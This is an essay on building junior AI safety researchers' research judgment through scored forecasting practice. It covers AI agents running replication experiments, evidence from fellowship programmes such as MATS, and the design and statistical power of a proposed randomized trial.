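Suppose a junior researcher sets aside three hours a week for 40 weeks, alongside two six-month projects. Each week she predicts the results of five small experiments from her own work and four published experiments whose results she hasn't read. Once a month, for ten months, she lists ten project ideas and predicts how her mentor will rate them. Each month she also picks a recent finding, predicts whether it will hold on another current model, and has an AI agent test it.

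| Judgment | Scored in a year | What practice could improve |
|---|---|---|
| Will a small experiment work? | 200 | Accuracy and calibration |
| Did a published experiment work? | 160 | Accuracy, though papers report too few failures |
| How will the mentor rate an idea? | 100 | Agreement with the mentor |
| Will a finding hold on another current model? | 10 | Perhaps a few specific lessons |
| Will a six-month project give a clear result? | 2 | Too few to tell |
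| Will its conclusions hold for much more capable systems? | 0 | Nothing that anyone could measure yet |

She finishes with 472 scored judgments, of which only two concern the outcome of a whole project.

Her calibration could improve within weeks, since 40 forecasts made with 80% confidence are enough to reveal serious overconfidence. Better accuracy is harder to detect. Her own experiments may become more predictable simply because she runs safer ones, so the published experiments are a fairer test. If she collects all 160 at the start and shuffles them, the last 80 should be about as hard as the first 80. If she got 60% right in the first half, she would need about 75% in the second for a statistically significant improvement, while a rise to 65% could easily be luck.

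The programme gives her no independent check on whether a question is worth asking. Her mentor's ratings include his opinion on that, and she can learn his reasons, but she and her mentor could both be wrong. The programme also leaves out physics puzzles, because her own experiments give answers almost as quickly and the skills she practises on them are closer to those her research needs. A pure theorist with few experiments to predict would have a better reason to use the puzzles.

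### When AI agents run the experiments

Ten replications a year would be a lot of extra work for a junior researcher, but AI agents make them more realistic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the research tasks that the company's staff delegate. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the rise may come from better choices about what to delegate.

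If the researcher needs three hours to run a small experiment herself but 20 minutes to brief an agent and check its work, she can start nine times as many experiments in the same time. But the answers may be less reliable. Suppose she has 100 ideas, 50 of which are good, and an agent tests each one properly 46% of the time. If every botched test looks like a failed idea, she will see 23 successes and 77 failures, and 27 of the failures (35%) will be good ideas. She would catch many of the botched tests if she checked them carefully, but that takes time and skill.

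For now, people make most of the larger choices. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, an article about an earlier OpenAI report, notes that agents rarely did high-level planning. In the November report, OpenAI's researchers still criticized agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed for the GPT-6 Astra model, but said the company's agent Codex had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

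Agents may also leave people with fewer chances to practise. Olah argues that nobody can develop taste without hands-on work, and he advises newcomers to help with someone else's project. Agents now do much of the work such a helper would have done. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

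Some scientists also ask AI what to study. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan. They often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when exploring research directions, but typically supplied the idea themselves when developing a specific question. The findings don't show whether the scientists' judgment got better or worse. A researcher who wants to keep practising her judgment could rank her own ideas before asking for the AI's.

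### What existing programmes have measured

Fellowships have published many figures about their participants, but few bear on judgment. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, fellows rated the improvement in their research taste at an average of 1.35 points out of 10. Such self-ratings are weak evidence, since Oskamp's readers became much more confident about their case without becoming much more accurate. Mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but this doesn't show how much the programme improved the fellows' ability.

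Career outcomes for MATS alumni look good. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 80% work directly in AI safety or security. In an earlier survey that Richards describes, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, though only 46% of alumni answered. But people who apply to MATS usually want these jobs already, and getting one doesn't show that someone chooses good projects. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which analyzes a later survey with 123 respondents, warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and that their views about what MATS did for them are not a controlled estimate of its effect.

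*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reports an audit of 17 programmes, including MATS. None of them published data on a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. The available figures therefore can't show whether any of these programmes improved research judgment.

### A trial

A trial of the year-long programme would need about 150 junior researchers. The organizers would randomly assign half to scored practice, perhaps compressing the 120 hours into ten hours a week for 12 weeks. The other half, an active control group, would spend the same hours with the same mentors discussing the same papers and project ideas, but without making predictions or receiving scores. Participants in both groups should expect to benefit.

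Afterwards, everyone would be given 60 pairs of proposed experiments, predict which one in each pair gave a clear answer, and state their confidence. AI agents could run both experiments in every pair beforehand, much as they did in Kanke's study, with people checking the work. The organizers would keep the results secret from trainers and participants. They could draw 20 of the pairs from a subfield that the training didn't cover, to see whether any improvement carries over to it.

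With 60 pairs, chance alone would give each person's score a standard deviation of about 6.3 percentage points. If real differences in skill add another 6 points, the total is √(6.3² + 6²) = 8.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 64% correct, the trial would need this many people in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 8.7² / 4² ≈ 74

A MATS cohort has about 120 fellows, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, so two cohorts would be enough. The organizers should report accuracy and calibration separately, because the intelligence analysts' course seems mainly to have made people less confident.

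A year later, participants would judge a new set of pairs. Reviewers who didn't know which group each person had been in would also assess whether that person's real projects had answered their original questions. With two projects per person, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference, such as 66% against 50%.

The organizers could also ask everyone, at the start and end of training, which current findings will still hold for models released one, three and five years later, and score the forecasts as those models appear. If the trained group did better on the one-year questions but not on the five-year ones, the researcher would have reason to trust her training when she judges project A and to be more careful about project B.
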